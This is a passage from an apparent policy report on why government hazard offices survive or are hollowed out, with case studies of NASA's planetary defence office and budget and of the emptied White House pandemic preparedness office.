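Legislators who fear losing the next election may insulate an agency from later political control, which political scientists call "hardwiring" a policy. A new majority could repeal the insulation, but Lewis argued that insulated agencies survive because presidents have less scope to pull them away from what Congress wants. Congress therefore has less reason to abolish them. He found that these agencies had significantly longer expected lifespans than others, and concluded that the bureaucracy is increasingly insulated from presidents.

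Survival of this kind does not guarantee independence. Lewis cites work by Snyder and Weingast showing that presidents typically gained control of the National Labor Relations Board within about two years through appointments, despite its members' fixed terms. This finding hardly applies to the American offices for neglected hazards, because they all answer to the president or to an agency head the president chooses.

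### Party, size and deficits

An agency is most at risk of closure when its political opponents control both Congress and the presidency. In Lewis's 2002 analysis, an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Risk was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, whichever party it was. When an agency began under one party's full control and later faced the other's, the risk more than tripled, and the agency was about 20 percent less likely to last ten years. The pandemic office was in that position in January 2025. Democrats had held both chambers and the White House when its law passed in December 2022, and Republicans now held all three. Berry and colleagues similarly argued that a Congress is most likely to kill, cut or transform programs it inherited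 from a Congress with a very different party balance.

Lewis expected larger agencies to be less likely to close, but size had little effect. He measured size by whether an agency had its own budget line, as 62 percent did. Agencies with a budget line closed slightly less often, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. He got the same result using the size of the budget. This is some evidence against the idea that a budget line keeps an office open. It doesn't directly show whether a budget line keeps funding steady, since an office can survive for decades on a shrinking budget.

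Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was larger, even though politicians nearly always justify closing an agency as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, through severance pay, relocation and moving its duties elsewhere. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, told Congress in 1996 that an official study of the Reagan administration's plan to abolish the Department of Energy had found savings of only $3.5 million, from eliminating her office and staff. Carpenter and Lewis estimated that an agency's chance of surviving fifty years was more than 15 percentage points higher under persistently large deficits than under surpluses.

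The deficit result is less secure than the others. It weakened when the analysis accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, and in one model it was no longer statistically significant. It probably offers little reassurance to a small hazard office, since laying off twenty people costs little.

### The British evidence

American findings would predict frequent closures after a change of party in a system like Britain's, where one party usually controls both the government and the legislature that could stop it. Greasley and Hanretty expected a large effect and found almost none. A body's risk of closure did not depend on how far the current government stood from the one that created it on a left-right scale built from annual budget speeches.

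They suggest several explanations. British governments may not shape new bodies to suit their own party, or they may avoid closing the other party's bodies for fear that it will retaliate when it returns to power. The bodies may also follow ministers' wishes closely enough that nobody needs to close them. This last explanation would be troubling for a hazard office, because it would mean the office had survived by giving up some of its purpose. The evidence is limited because the governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, in 1997, so the measure of distance relies heavily on shifts within each party's time in office.

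A body's function mattered more. Regulators, which governments create partly to reassure investors that the rules will not change, faced about half the risk of closure of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Executive bodies and departments without a minister faced a little over half the risk of purely advisory ones. Governments further to the right closed more bodies at ordinary levels of debt. The effect of debt depended on a body's age and the government's politics, so the study neither confirms nor clearly contradicts the American result on deficits. The UK AI Security Institute is outside the sample because it is part of a department, not an arm's-length body.

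### Alive on paper

All of these agency studies record only whether an agency survived, so one with 500 staff and one with none both count as open. Carpenter and Lewis say they left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, partly because they considered such cases rare and often followed by formal closure. Greasley and Hanretty looked for reliable figures on the staff and costs of British bodies over their study period but found none.

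A count of how many agencies survive can miss the responsibilities they lose, as happened with Britain's Food Standards Agency. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government might abolish the agency. It survived, but lost responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what the label claims. When horse meat later turned up in beef ready meals, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes.

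The American staff cuts of 2025 make it hard to keep treating hollowing out as rare. Federal employment fell 9.9 percent, from 2,313,216 in September 2024 to 2,084,618 in January 2026, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026). A brief from American University (2026) puts staff losses at 92 percent at the foreign aid agency USAID, 51 percent at the Council on Environmental Quality and 46 percent at the Federal Student Aid office, but only 1 percent at the Department of Homeland Security. The environmental council lost half its staff even though Congress had created it by law. The pandemic office, the extreme case, lost all its staff.

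Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, calls the speed and volume of the president's actions "breathtaking". The choice of targets was less unusual. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, reports an analysis by Adam Bonica that found liberal-leaning agencies were more likely to be targeted, and compares this with Ronald Reagan's approach in the 1980s. Party politics, which predicted closures in the older data, therefore seems to predict staff cuts as well.

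Some of the cuts did not last. The administration put nearly all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community service programs, on leave and ordered an end to almost half its grants. *DOGE's Final Failure*, from Wake Up To Politics, reports that a judge ordered the agency to restore the staff and the grants, and that by September 2025 the administration confirmed it was spending all of the year's AmeriCorps money. Moves against the National Endowment for the Humanities and two government-funded broadcasters also met legal obstacles. AmeriCorps had staff and grant recipients who were visibly harmed by the cuts, and an appropriation that the administration had to spend. An office that only coordinates other departments has few people who could sue on its behalf.

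## A budget line of its own: NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office

NASA's asteroid office pays for telescopes, university research groups and spacecraft, and since fiscal year 2018 that money has had its own budget line. Both features should make its funding more secure than that of an office that only coordinates other departments. NASA was spending money on asteroids long before the office opened in January 2016, so the budget can be compared before and after.

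### The money, year by year

NASA began its first sustained search for hazardous asteroids in 1998 and spent roughly $3 million to $5 million a year on it for about twelve years. The 2005 law that set the 90 percent goal also added asteroid warning to the statutory list of NASA's purposes, but it specified no money. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, notes that for the next five years the search still cost less than $4 million a year, which was below the travel budget for staff at NASA's headquarters. Casey Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, so he advocates for this spending as well as writing its history.

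The table gives his figures in millions of dollars. "Spacecraft" means DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test of 2022. The last column is the remainder, most of which went to ground-based telescope searches.

| Fiscal year | Requested by the president | Received | Spacecraft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
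| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2016 (office opens) | 50 | 50 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2018 (own budget line) | 50 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 | 59 |

NASA did not receive the increase requested for 2011 until 2012, probably because Congress ran the government on stopgap funding throughout 2011. The total fell after 2019, to $137.8 million in 2023. It then more than doubled, to $296.7 million in 2024, as NASA began building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor to look for asteroids. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows a request of $304.2 million for 2026.

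Between 2008 and 2023 the budget grew about 42-fold, or roughly 30-fold after inflation. Most of the proportional growth came before the office opened in 2016. Spending rose twelve-fold between 2008 and 2015, from $3.3 million to $40 million, and then about three and a half times between 2015 and 2023. In dollars, however, only $37 million of the $134 million increase came before the office opened. Some accounts misdate the office to 2019, when the new budget line first included a large mission. Using that date would put even more of the growth before the office.

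### Why the budget grew

Close calls in space have usually led to new policy. After the asteroid Asclepius passed near Earth in 1989, Congress ordered a study in 1990 of how to search for others. In 1994, the year fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, a House bill asked NASA to look for objects at least a kilometre across. Late in 2004, astronomers briefly thought that Apophis, an asteroid discovered that year, might strike Earth in 2029. The 90 percent goal became law in 2005, but the budget stayed at a few million dollars until the 2010s.

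Dreier observes that the case for searching was as good in 2005 as in 2010, so he attributes the increase in funding to a political change in the human spaceflight program. In 2009 a committee convened by the Obama administration judged NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one possible intermediate destination. The next budget request proposed cancelling the Moon program and increasing funding for the asteroid search fivefold, partly to find destinations for astronauts. The 2014 request proposed doubling the search budget. NASA again tied the increase to human spaceflight, because it needed to find a small asteroid that it could tow into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit.

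The Chelyabinsk explosion doesn't explain the 2014 increase, because it happened in February 2013, after the White House had settled the request.

In Dreier's view, DART got its money for a more local reason. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission, was finishing a probe to the Sun in 2017 and had no planetary mission of its own to follow it. Congress began paying for DART in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed it, by giving planetary defence $10 million and then $26 million more than the president had requested. The mission kept a skilled workforce employed, which makes this client politics of the kind Wilson described.

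Dreier relies mostly on timing and on the reasons NASA gave in its budget documents, which are written to persuade Congress. He also credits a 2010 report by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, with providing a scientific basis for the first increase, so spaceflight was probably not the only cause. For DART, he infers the motives of members of Congress from the location of the work. Still, the broad pattern is hard to explain otherwise, because NASA had a legal duty to search and an approaching deadline for years, and neither brought in money.

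Later events also fit Wildavsky's idea of a budget base. In 2017 NASA gave up the plan to tow an asteroid, which had been the reason for the larger search budget. The search budget dropped from $43.9 million to $35 million the following year, but it never went back to anything like $4 million.

### What the office changed

The president's requests did not rise soon after the office opened, as they should have if the office had brought in money by asking for it. The request for 2016, which went to Congress almost a year before the office existed, was $50 million, and so were the requests for 2017 and 2018. All the growth in those two years came from Congress, and DART received more than the full increase, which left less for everything else in 2018 than in 2015.

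Requests then tripled in 2019, when NASA formally proposed DART. The office may deserve some credit despite the delay, since budgets take more than a year to prepare and a new office needs time to make its case. The separate line had appeared the year before, which suggests that NASA created it partly because it was about to fund a spacecraft. If so, the line was as much a result of the increase as a cause of it.

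The budget for everything except spacecraft was $40.5 million in 2014 and $41.0 million in 2024, when NEO Surveyor received a further $255.7 million. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the 2024 sum bought roughly a quarter less.

Surveys found nearly 500 objects of 140 metres or more in 2014 and about 400 in 2024, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, so discoveries did not speed up either. The share of such objects found rose from 24 to 45 percent, which the auditors attribute mostly to NASA bringing its asteroid work together under one office and to that office's subsequent work. But the share is cumulative, so a steady rate of discovery would have raised it by about as much without the office. The office's defenders could fairly reply that the easiest objects get found first, and that keeping the rate near 400 a year with ageing telescopes took more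 effort than reaching 500 had.

Some of the office's clearest contributions cost very little. In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for telling the rest of the government about a possible impact. It had one by January 2025, when the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent. NASA notified federal agencies and the United Nations' office for space affairs. New observations in February reduced the chance to almost nothing. NASA also increased its formal partnerships with other federal agencies from two to four, and it has run impact exercises with the emergency agency FEMA about every two years since 2013.

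### NEO Surveyor and the price of an uneven budget

The strongest evidence that the budget line mattered is NEO Surveyor, a mission that could not get started without it. It began as a proposal called NEOCam, an infrared telescope that would find dark asteroids by their heat and could look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. Its backers entered it more than once in Discovery, NASA's competition for planetary missions costing roughly $500 million to $1 billion. It reached the final round and received money for further study, but never won.

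Discovery selects missions for their scientific value, but NEOCam's main purpose was protection. The National Academies concluded in 2019 that operational work on planetary defence is at a disadvantage when it competes with exploratory science for money. The Small Bodies Assessment Group, a forum through which scientists advise NASA on asteroids and comets, went further, saying that much of the scientific community did not regard such work as valuable. In September 2019 NASA announced that it would build the telescope as the second mission on the new planetary defence line, where it no longer had to compete with missions such as probes to Venus or a comet. NASA's science leadership had also changed since the earlier competitions, and the new leaders were more sympathetic to missions with a public purpose.

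The budget line got the telescope approved but did not keep its funding stable. The project did not get the amount it requested from NASA in fiscal year 2021. NASA had projected that the project would need $174.2 million for 2023, but the president requested $39.9 million, and the project eventually received $90 million.

| | Estimate in May 2021 | Commitment in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $896 million to $991 million | $1,595 million |
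| Launch | February to June 2026 | No later than June 2028 |

Because of the shortage, the project team kept working on the telescope's instrument, the riskiest part, and postponed work on the rest of the spacecraft. That forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the mission for NASA, to renegotiate its contracts with two main suppliers, the Space Dynamics Laboratory and BAE Systems. The renegotiated work cost an extra $136 million, more than the $84 million shortfall in the 2023 budget. The auditors blame unstable funding for the rise in total cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. They are probably right about much of it, though the 2021 figure was a preliminary range, and cost estimates for spacecraft often rise once engineers finish the design.

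Each year's delay in launching the telescope also postpones reaching the 90 percent goal by about a year. The telescope is supposed to meet that goal within 10 to 12 years of starting work, or around 2040. At the average pace from 2014 to 2025, about two percentage points a year, NASA would meet it in the late 2040s.

Congress backed the project in the NASA Authorization Act of 2022, which directed the agency to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it meets the 90 percent goal. This time funding followed, and by 2024 the telescope was receiving $255.7 million a year. The project passed its main design review in February 2025, but after allowing for known risks it had no reserves left for unexpected costs. In October 2026 NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready, and NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) shows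 it on an assembly ring in a BAE Systems clean room. The telescope could launch as early as September 2027, and NASA is still committed to launching it by June 2028.

### One civil servant, twice

NASA's auditors have examined the asteroid program closely twice. In September 2014 they recommended a formal program, and NASA officials used that recommendation to justify creating the office. The second audit ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The auditors interviewed officials at NASA headquarters, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, FEMA and two observatories, checked the telescope project's cost records, and compared NASA's planetary defense strategy with a federal list of good practices for interagency work.

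They concluded that the management problem of 2014 "largely remains". One full-time civil servant was still in charge, now with a contractor to help, while the job had grown to include space missions, international groups and a strategy with 8 goals and 42 actions. Some NASA offices did not know they had tasks under that strategy, and others did not know which of their staff was responsible.

In July 2023 NASA's own policy office wrote in a draft report that the asteroid office was short of staff and lost out to prominent missions such as Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring rocks back from Mars. The policy office never released the report because it expected resistance from NASA's leaders, and in March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office. The asteroid office wrote its own proposal in September 2023 for a more senior head and two new posts. It presented the proposal to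 managers in March 2024, but nothing had come of it by January 2025. One official in the Planetary Science Division agreed that the post of Planetary Defense Officer deserved a higher grade but said other posts were ahead of it.

Ground-based telescopes have problems too. They have found 97 percent of the known objects of 140 metres or more, but the equipment NASA uses for surveys is on average more than 21 years old. One observatory in Hawaii has two cameras that need replacing, and manufacturers no longer support some of its parts. Staff at the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona warned that many of their colleagues may retire soon and that grants don't pay to train successors. The main radar antenna for studying asteroids, at Goldstone in California, was due to close for two years of maintenance from 2026.

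The auditors made six recommendations, and NASA accepted five fully and one in part.

| Recommendation | NASA's reply | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Fund NEO Surveyor steadily, or tell Congress promptly if other missions must come first | Accepted | November 2026 |
| Plan the future role of existing ground telescopes with the National Science Foundation | Accepted, if money allows | November 2026 |
| Write a detailed strategy and long-range roadmap | Accepted | March 2027 |
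| Give the office a proper management structure | Accepted | March 2026 |
| Add measures, progress tracking and resource forecasts to the strategy | Accepted, once the new structure exists | March 2026 |
| Check that NASA's deep-space antennas will have time for the telescope's data | Accepted in part | March 2026 |

Five of the six dates had passed by December 2026. The recommendation on funding has had the most visible result, since both of the president's later budget requests included money for the telescope while proposing to cut most of the science around it. Staffing was always going to be harder to fix. NASA lost about a fifth of its workforce in 2025, and in 2026 it rearranged its directorates and budget structure. The office had already had to wait for a more senior head, and it is badly placed in a shrinking agency.

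### The budget fights of 2026 and 2027

The president's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut NASA's planetary science budget by almost a third from its 2024 level, from $2,764 million to $1,891 million. But it would have increased planetary defence funding by 2.5 percent, raising its share of planetary science from 11 to 16 percent. All of the increase would have gone to NEO Surveyor, and funding for the rest of planetary defence would have fallen from $41.0 million to $37.9 million.

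The same request proposed cancelling OSIRIS-APEX, the mission to Apophis. NASA had planned to reuse a spacecraft that had already brought back samples from another asteroid, and to reach Apophis in June 2029, shortly after it passes Earth. The mission's findings would help anyone who later had to deflect an asteroid, but NASA funded it as science, outside the planetary defence line. The request kept the other mission, which concerned the same hazard and was funded through that line.

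The budget line may not be what protected NEO Surveyor. The request for 2027, published in April 2026, proposed cutting NASA's science funding by 46 percent, and Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 missions that the request would probably end. Nearly half were spacecraft that, like the one bound for Apophis, had finished their original missions and were working on extensions. The request funded NEO Surveyor, but it also funded Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, and the Roman space telescope, neither of which is for planetary defense. All three were due to launch within about two years. A mission that close to launch is expensive to abandon, which could by itself explain why the request funded NEO Surveyor.

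Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026. *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report* describes a final agreement that supported NASA's programs across the board. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists planetary science at $2,541 million, about $650 million above the request. OSIRIS-APEX also survived, and Dani Mendoza DellaGiustina of the University of Arizona, who leads the mission, said that its usefulness for planetary defence helped to save it. Being useful for planetary defence can apparently help a mission in Congress even when the mission is funded outside the planetary defence budget line.

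Congress had not finished the 2027 appropriations bills by mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. In May the House Appropriations Committee had approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The NEO Surveyor money was meant to keep the launch on schedule (American Geophysical Union [AGU], 2026). The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* reports that the committee's bill would cut Earth science by 38.5 percent but planetary science by only 1.6 percent. The Senate's version, released on 12 November, would give NASA's science programs $7.43 billion, compared with $6 billion in the House bill and $3.9 billion in the request. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reports that the senators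 kept the old budget structure because NASA's reorganisation had come too late and with too little detail. NASA may still change where the asteroid money appears in its budget.

The telescope also has supporters with local reasons to back it. In *NEO Surveyor*, a letter to the appropriations subcommittee that handles NASA, four senators from Arizona, California and New Mexico asked for $320 million for the mission (Kelly, Padilla and colleagues, 2026). California has the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Arizona has the Catalina Sky Survey.

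Supporters like these will have less to defend after the telescope launches. NASA's 2026 budget documents projected $346.3 million for planetary defence in 2027, then $81.0 million in 2028, $84.1 million in 2029 and $74.0 million in 2030. Spending normally falls when a spacecraft is finished, but the line would lose more than three quarters of its money in one year because NASA has no approved mission to follow the telescope. The National Academies have urged NASA to prepare a mission that could fly past a threatening asteroid at short notice. The auditors found that the asteroid office could not write a detailed plan without knowing how much money to expect, and managers would not commit money without a detailed plan.

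The office has never had stable funding. Its total budget has doubled in some years, and NASA expects it to fall steeply in another. The roughly $40 million for searches is steadier, but inflation has been reducing its value since before the office opened. The budget line has worked well for funding one large mission at a time.

### Should the job belong to the Space Force?

Some people think the problem is that NASA is the host agency. David's *NASA or the Space Force* describes a proposal by Peter Garretson, a defence analyst at the American Foreign Policy Council, to give the job to the US military. Garretson sees planetary defence as operational work, like watching for missiles, and thinks NASA treats it as an extra duty beside its real work of science and discovery. He wants the president to formally assign it to US Space Command, with the Space Force building the equipment. He sees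 it as a natural extension of Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump announced in May 2025. The Space Force also has a much larger new budget.

Rusty Schweickart, who flew on Apollo 9 and has worked on asteroid defence for many years, rejects the idea because he thinks people everywhere would suspect any country's military of serving its own interests. Governments would have to start acting four to seven years before the predicted impact, when the chance of a collision might be only one in five or one in twenty and nobody would know exactly where the asteroid would land. The rest of the world would have to trust whoever was announcing the odds and deciding how to push the asteroid. Garretson replies that armed forces already cooperate widely across borders, and that the countries able to deflect an asteroid are mostly nuclear powers whose militaries would be talking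 anyway.

Garretson's diagnosis has support from the auditors, who also describe an operational program that fits poorly in a science directorate. His remedy would do less to solve the funding problem. Asteroid searches would have to compete with missile defence and spy satellites, and $300 million a year would be a much smaller share of the military's budget than of NASA's. Most of the people searching are civilian astronomers, and the warning network that NASA coordinates has over 70 signatories in about 30 countries, some of which might be reluctant to report to the US military.

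Congress has shown little sign of wanting the change. At a hearing in May 2025, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, said that protecting the planet from asteroids "must be a top priority for NASA". The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7273* (2026), a bill to authorize NASA's programs, has a section on planetary defence. The Space Force already uses its tracking technology to look for objects and shares data on those that enter the atmosphere, under an agreement with NASA, and it can continue to do so without taking over responsibility for planetary defence.

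## A mandate in law: the White House pandemic office

NASA was paying for asteroid searches years before it had an asteroid office. In December 2022, by contrast, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law and set its director's salary and long list of duties, but provided no money. Congress passed the law in response to the government's poor handling of the first months of COVID-19. The law also followed more than two decades in which presidents set up White House biosecurity teams that they or their successors dissolved.

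### Teams that presidents made and unmade

In 1998 President Clinton added a health security adviser, Kenneth Bernard, to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. The job ended when George W. Bush took office in 2001. After letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, Bush brought Bernard back to run biodefence for a new Homeland Security Council. In 2009 President Obama merged that council's staff into the NSC's, arguing that the White House should not treat domestic and foreign threats separately. The merger eliminated the separate biodefence office.

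After the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, the Obama administration created an NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. It was running by 2016 and remained in place after the change of president in 2017. In May 2018, a month after John Bolton became national security adviser, the directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left, and Bolton folded it into a larger directorate that also covered arms control and weapons of mass destruction.

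Two former heads of these directorates argued about the merger in the Washington Post in March 2020. Beth Cameron, the first head of the Ebola-era directorate, wrote that closing it had left nobody in the White House clearly in charge when the coronavirus appeared, and that the government lost time as a result. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied that nobody had dissolved the earlier office. He argued that the NSC staff had become bloated, and that the three subjects overlapped so much that putting their experts together made the work stronger. Both could be right, since most of the expertise may well have stayed even though the White House no longer had a senior official who worked only on outbreaks.

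It is hard to say how much the merger mattered in 2020, since the government also made mistakes that no White House directorate controlled, such as sending out a faulty coronavirus test. Having the directorate did not guarantee good preparation either. Obama's staff had left a playbook for responding to outbreaks, and officials briefed the new administration on it in 2017, when the directorate still existed. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reposted a commentary that cites Politico's finding that the playbook was shelved.

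President Biden restored the directorate by executive order on 20 January 2021. The new pandemic office did not replace it. Goodman reports in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* that Raj Panjabi, who led the NSC team, remained responsible for global threats while the new office took on domestic ones.

### Which words bind a president

Senators Murray, a Democrat, and Burr, a Republican, wrote the bill that created the office. The resulting section of the U.S. Code opens with "There is established", which takes effect without any action by a president. An executive order therefore cannot abolish the office, whereas a memo from the national security adviser could abolish an NSC directorate. Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told Goodman that a president cannot dismantle an agency that Congress has set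 up "or transform it into another".

The statute is much weaker on whether anybody has to work there. The office "shall be headed by a Director", whom the president appoints. That is the only "shall" that applies to the president, and it has no deadline, though Congress set deadlines elsewhere in the same section, some as short as ten days. The more natural reading is that Congress expected a director, since almost everything else in the section depends on having one. But a lawyer for the White House could point to a nearby section, under which the president "shall appoint" the health department's assistant secretary for emergencies with the Senate's consent, and argue that the pandemic office's section only describes how a director gets the job and doesn't order the president to choose one. Even on the more natural reading, a president who says the search is still going on has not obviously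 broken the law.

Nearly all the other duties fall on the director:

- advising the president and coordinating the departments;
- sitting on the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council;
- chairing, jointly with the health secretary, the group that plans federal purchases of vaccines, drugs and tests;
- making sure that lessons from exercises and past outbreaks lead to changes, "to the maximum extent feasible".

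The director's duties, some of which have deadlines, fall to nobody when the post is vacant. The director had to review existing federal plans by 29 December 2023 and report to the president and two congressional committees by 29 June 2024, then every two years. The director also had to publish a five-year outlook on biological threats within the office's first year. When a federal response begins to a biological threat that may endanger national security, the director must appoint a liaison to affected industries within ten days.

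| Subject | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The office | It exists | Whether anyone works in it |
| The director | The president makes the appointment | When; the Senate has no vote |
| Staff | Nothing; the director "may" hire up to 25 | Any number from zero up |
| Advice | The director gives it | Whether the president listens |
| Reports | The director submits them by set dates | What happens if none arrives |
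| Money | Nothing | The amount and the source |

Federal law typically limits an acting official to 210 days in a Senate-confirmed post, which puts some pressure on a president to nominate somebody. This post does not require Senate confirmation, so the limit does not apply and the job can stay vacant indefinitely.

Offices created by statute tend to last longer than those a president creates alone, and this one has lasted. As of Public Law 119-102, the U.S. Code still listed the 2022 Act as the only source for the section on the office, so Congress had neither repealed nor tightened that section.

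### Borrowed people and unassigned money

The office's first director, Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, told Goodman that the lack of a budget was "one of the real challenges". Congress later added money to the budget of the Executive Office of the President but reserved none of it for the pandemic office. Friedrichs and his colleagues estimated that doing everything the law required would cost about $6.8 million a year, more than the office ever had.

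A Biden administration official told TIME that the office cost about $2 million to run in 2024. For 2025, Biden asked Congress for $6.2 million, mainly to hire more people. The request was about a fiftieth of what NASA received for planetary defence in 2024. Friedrichs blamed the missing money on stopgap laws that had kept agencies near their previous year's budgets. This explanation fits 2025 better than 2024, because Congress passed full-year spending laws in March 2024 and could have named the office in them.

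The office coped by borrowing staff from other parts of the government on temporary assignments, known as details. Their home agencies kept paying their salaries, so the $2 million probably understates what the office cost the taxpayer. Borrowing let the office open quickly with people who already knew the agencies they were coordinating. It also explains some of the disagreement about the office's size. TIME counted 18 people in January 2025, 14 of them career officials on temporary assignment, so at most four belonged to the office itself, including Friedrichs and the deputy director, Nikki Romanik. NOTUS gives 15 "employees" at the 2024 peak, while the higher figures from Goodman and Think Global Health are undated and may include people who came and went. These differences are small and matter less than the fact that most of the staff had another job to return to.

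### What the office did

Friedrichs started on 7 August 2023. For its first eight months the office did the COVID-19 team's work without formally holding the COVID-19 coordinator's powers. In April 2024 Biden issued an executive order that transferred those powers to the office and abolished the coordinator's post. Part of the office's authority therefore rested on an order that any later president could revoke.

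Bird flu took up much of the next ten months. In March 2024 officials found the H5N1 virus in American dairy cattle. The office began daily calls among the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agriculture department, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Institutes of Health and the health department's emergency staff. The calls later dropped to three a week, and to one a week by the end of the administration. Friedrichs said they were meant to ensure that everyone worked from the same facts and knew why a decision had been made.

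The federal response included compensating farmers, sending protective gear to the states and testing milk to find infected herds. The office also oversaw payments to stockpile millions more doses of an existing H5N1 vaccine, and worked with the drug company Moderna on a newer one in case the virus started spreading easily between people. Goodman credits the office with spending $2.8 billion on farmers' compensation, milk testing and other measures. But the office had no program budget, so it almost certainly helped decide how to spend other departments' money.

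By January 2025 the virus had infected at least 66 people in the United States, most of them dairy workers, and Louisiana had reported the first American death. There was no sign of spread between people, though nobody can tell whether the office helped prevent it. The agriculture department did not order national milk testing until December 2024, nearly nine months after the first infected herds, which suggests that a coordinating office can do little to hurry a department it does not control.

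The office also led the domestic response to clade I mpox, a more severe form of the virus than the one that spread worldwide in 2022, and to Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. It set up the Bio-5 Alliance with allied governments and drug companies to protect supplies of critical medicines. The Playbook for Biological Incident Response, which set out how agencies should work together in an outbreak, was meant to be the office's most lasting product. Friedrichs hoped it would give future administrations a plan from the start.

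### How the office emptied

In April 2024, while campaigning, Donald Trump told TIME that the office was a "way of giving out pork" and that he would probably disband it. His reason was that the country had learned a lot from COVID-19 and could mobilise when it needed to.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order on the structure of the NSC that gave a seat to the director of the pandemic office, but the director's post was vacant. Friedrichs and Romanik, as political appointees, had left to make way for successors, and several career officials were returning to their own agencies. Six people remained, according to Think Global Health. The statute lets the director arrange staff loans with other departments, so without a director nobody had clear authority to renew the old loans or request new ones. By some time in March one person was left, Goodman reported,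 and it was unclear who supervised that person. The office's pages had disappeared from the White House website. By the end of June the last of the six had left.

In February several news outlets had reported that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who once commanded the Army's infectious disease research institute, would run the office. Specialists felt "palpable relief", according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say*. But Parker was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, and the former leader who wrote in Think Global Health says Parker never became the office's director. In July 2026 NOTUS still described him as its appointed leader. The confusion arose partly because the White House never formally announced his appointment and did not answer questions about his title, budget or staff. Friedrichs never got a meeting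 to hand over the work.

Parker resigned in July 2025, STAT reported on July 30. The small NSC team he had taken over had already been shrinking. His departure left both that team and the pandemic office empty, and the White House without a senior official whose main job was pandemics.

That lasted about a year. When the director's second report to Congress fell due on 29 June 2026, the office had no director. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker by the health policy research group KFF, showed the post as vacant in June and listed Sara Brenner as director by August. The White House described the arrangement more loosely, as a detail from the health department "to lead" the office. It is unclear whether a detail counts as the presidential appointment in the statute, and a court will probably never decide.

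Brenner was the second-ranking official at the FDA before becoming a senior counsellor to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Former officials told NOTUS that she was experienced and had the administration's trust. *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, calls her a public vaccine sceptic, which is odd for someone whose job includes overseeing the government's development and purchase of vaccines. At about the same time, Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Commentators who counted two people in the pandemic office were probably including her.

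On 30 November 2026 the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA (ABC News, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*, 2026). Neither that report nor CIDRAP's named anyone to take over the pandemic office, which now either has a part-time leader or is vacant again.

### The case for doing without it

In July 2026 a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together to cover both global and domestic needs. The spokesperson added that the health department and the CDC were putting "innovation and gold-standard science" first and correcting what the White House regards as the damage of lockdowns and vaccine mandates.

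There is a reasonable case for having one person in one office, and the best version came from Panjabi, a former Biden official who had seen the division between the NSC and the new office from the inside. He told Goodman in March 2025 that the NSC has a strong process for getting departments to agree on policy, and that its staff use a separate computer system that they sometimes need to get things done. Having two White House teams for one hazard can also leave people unsure which is in charge. Morrison made a similar argument in defending the 2018 merger. The statute itself requires the director to avoid unnecessarily duplicating other bodies' work.

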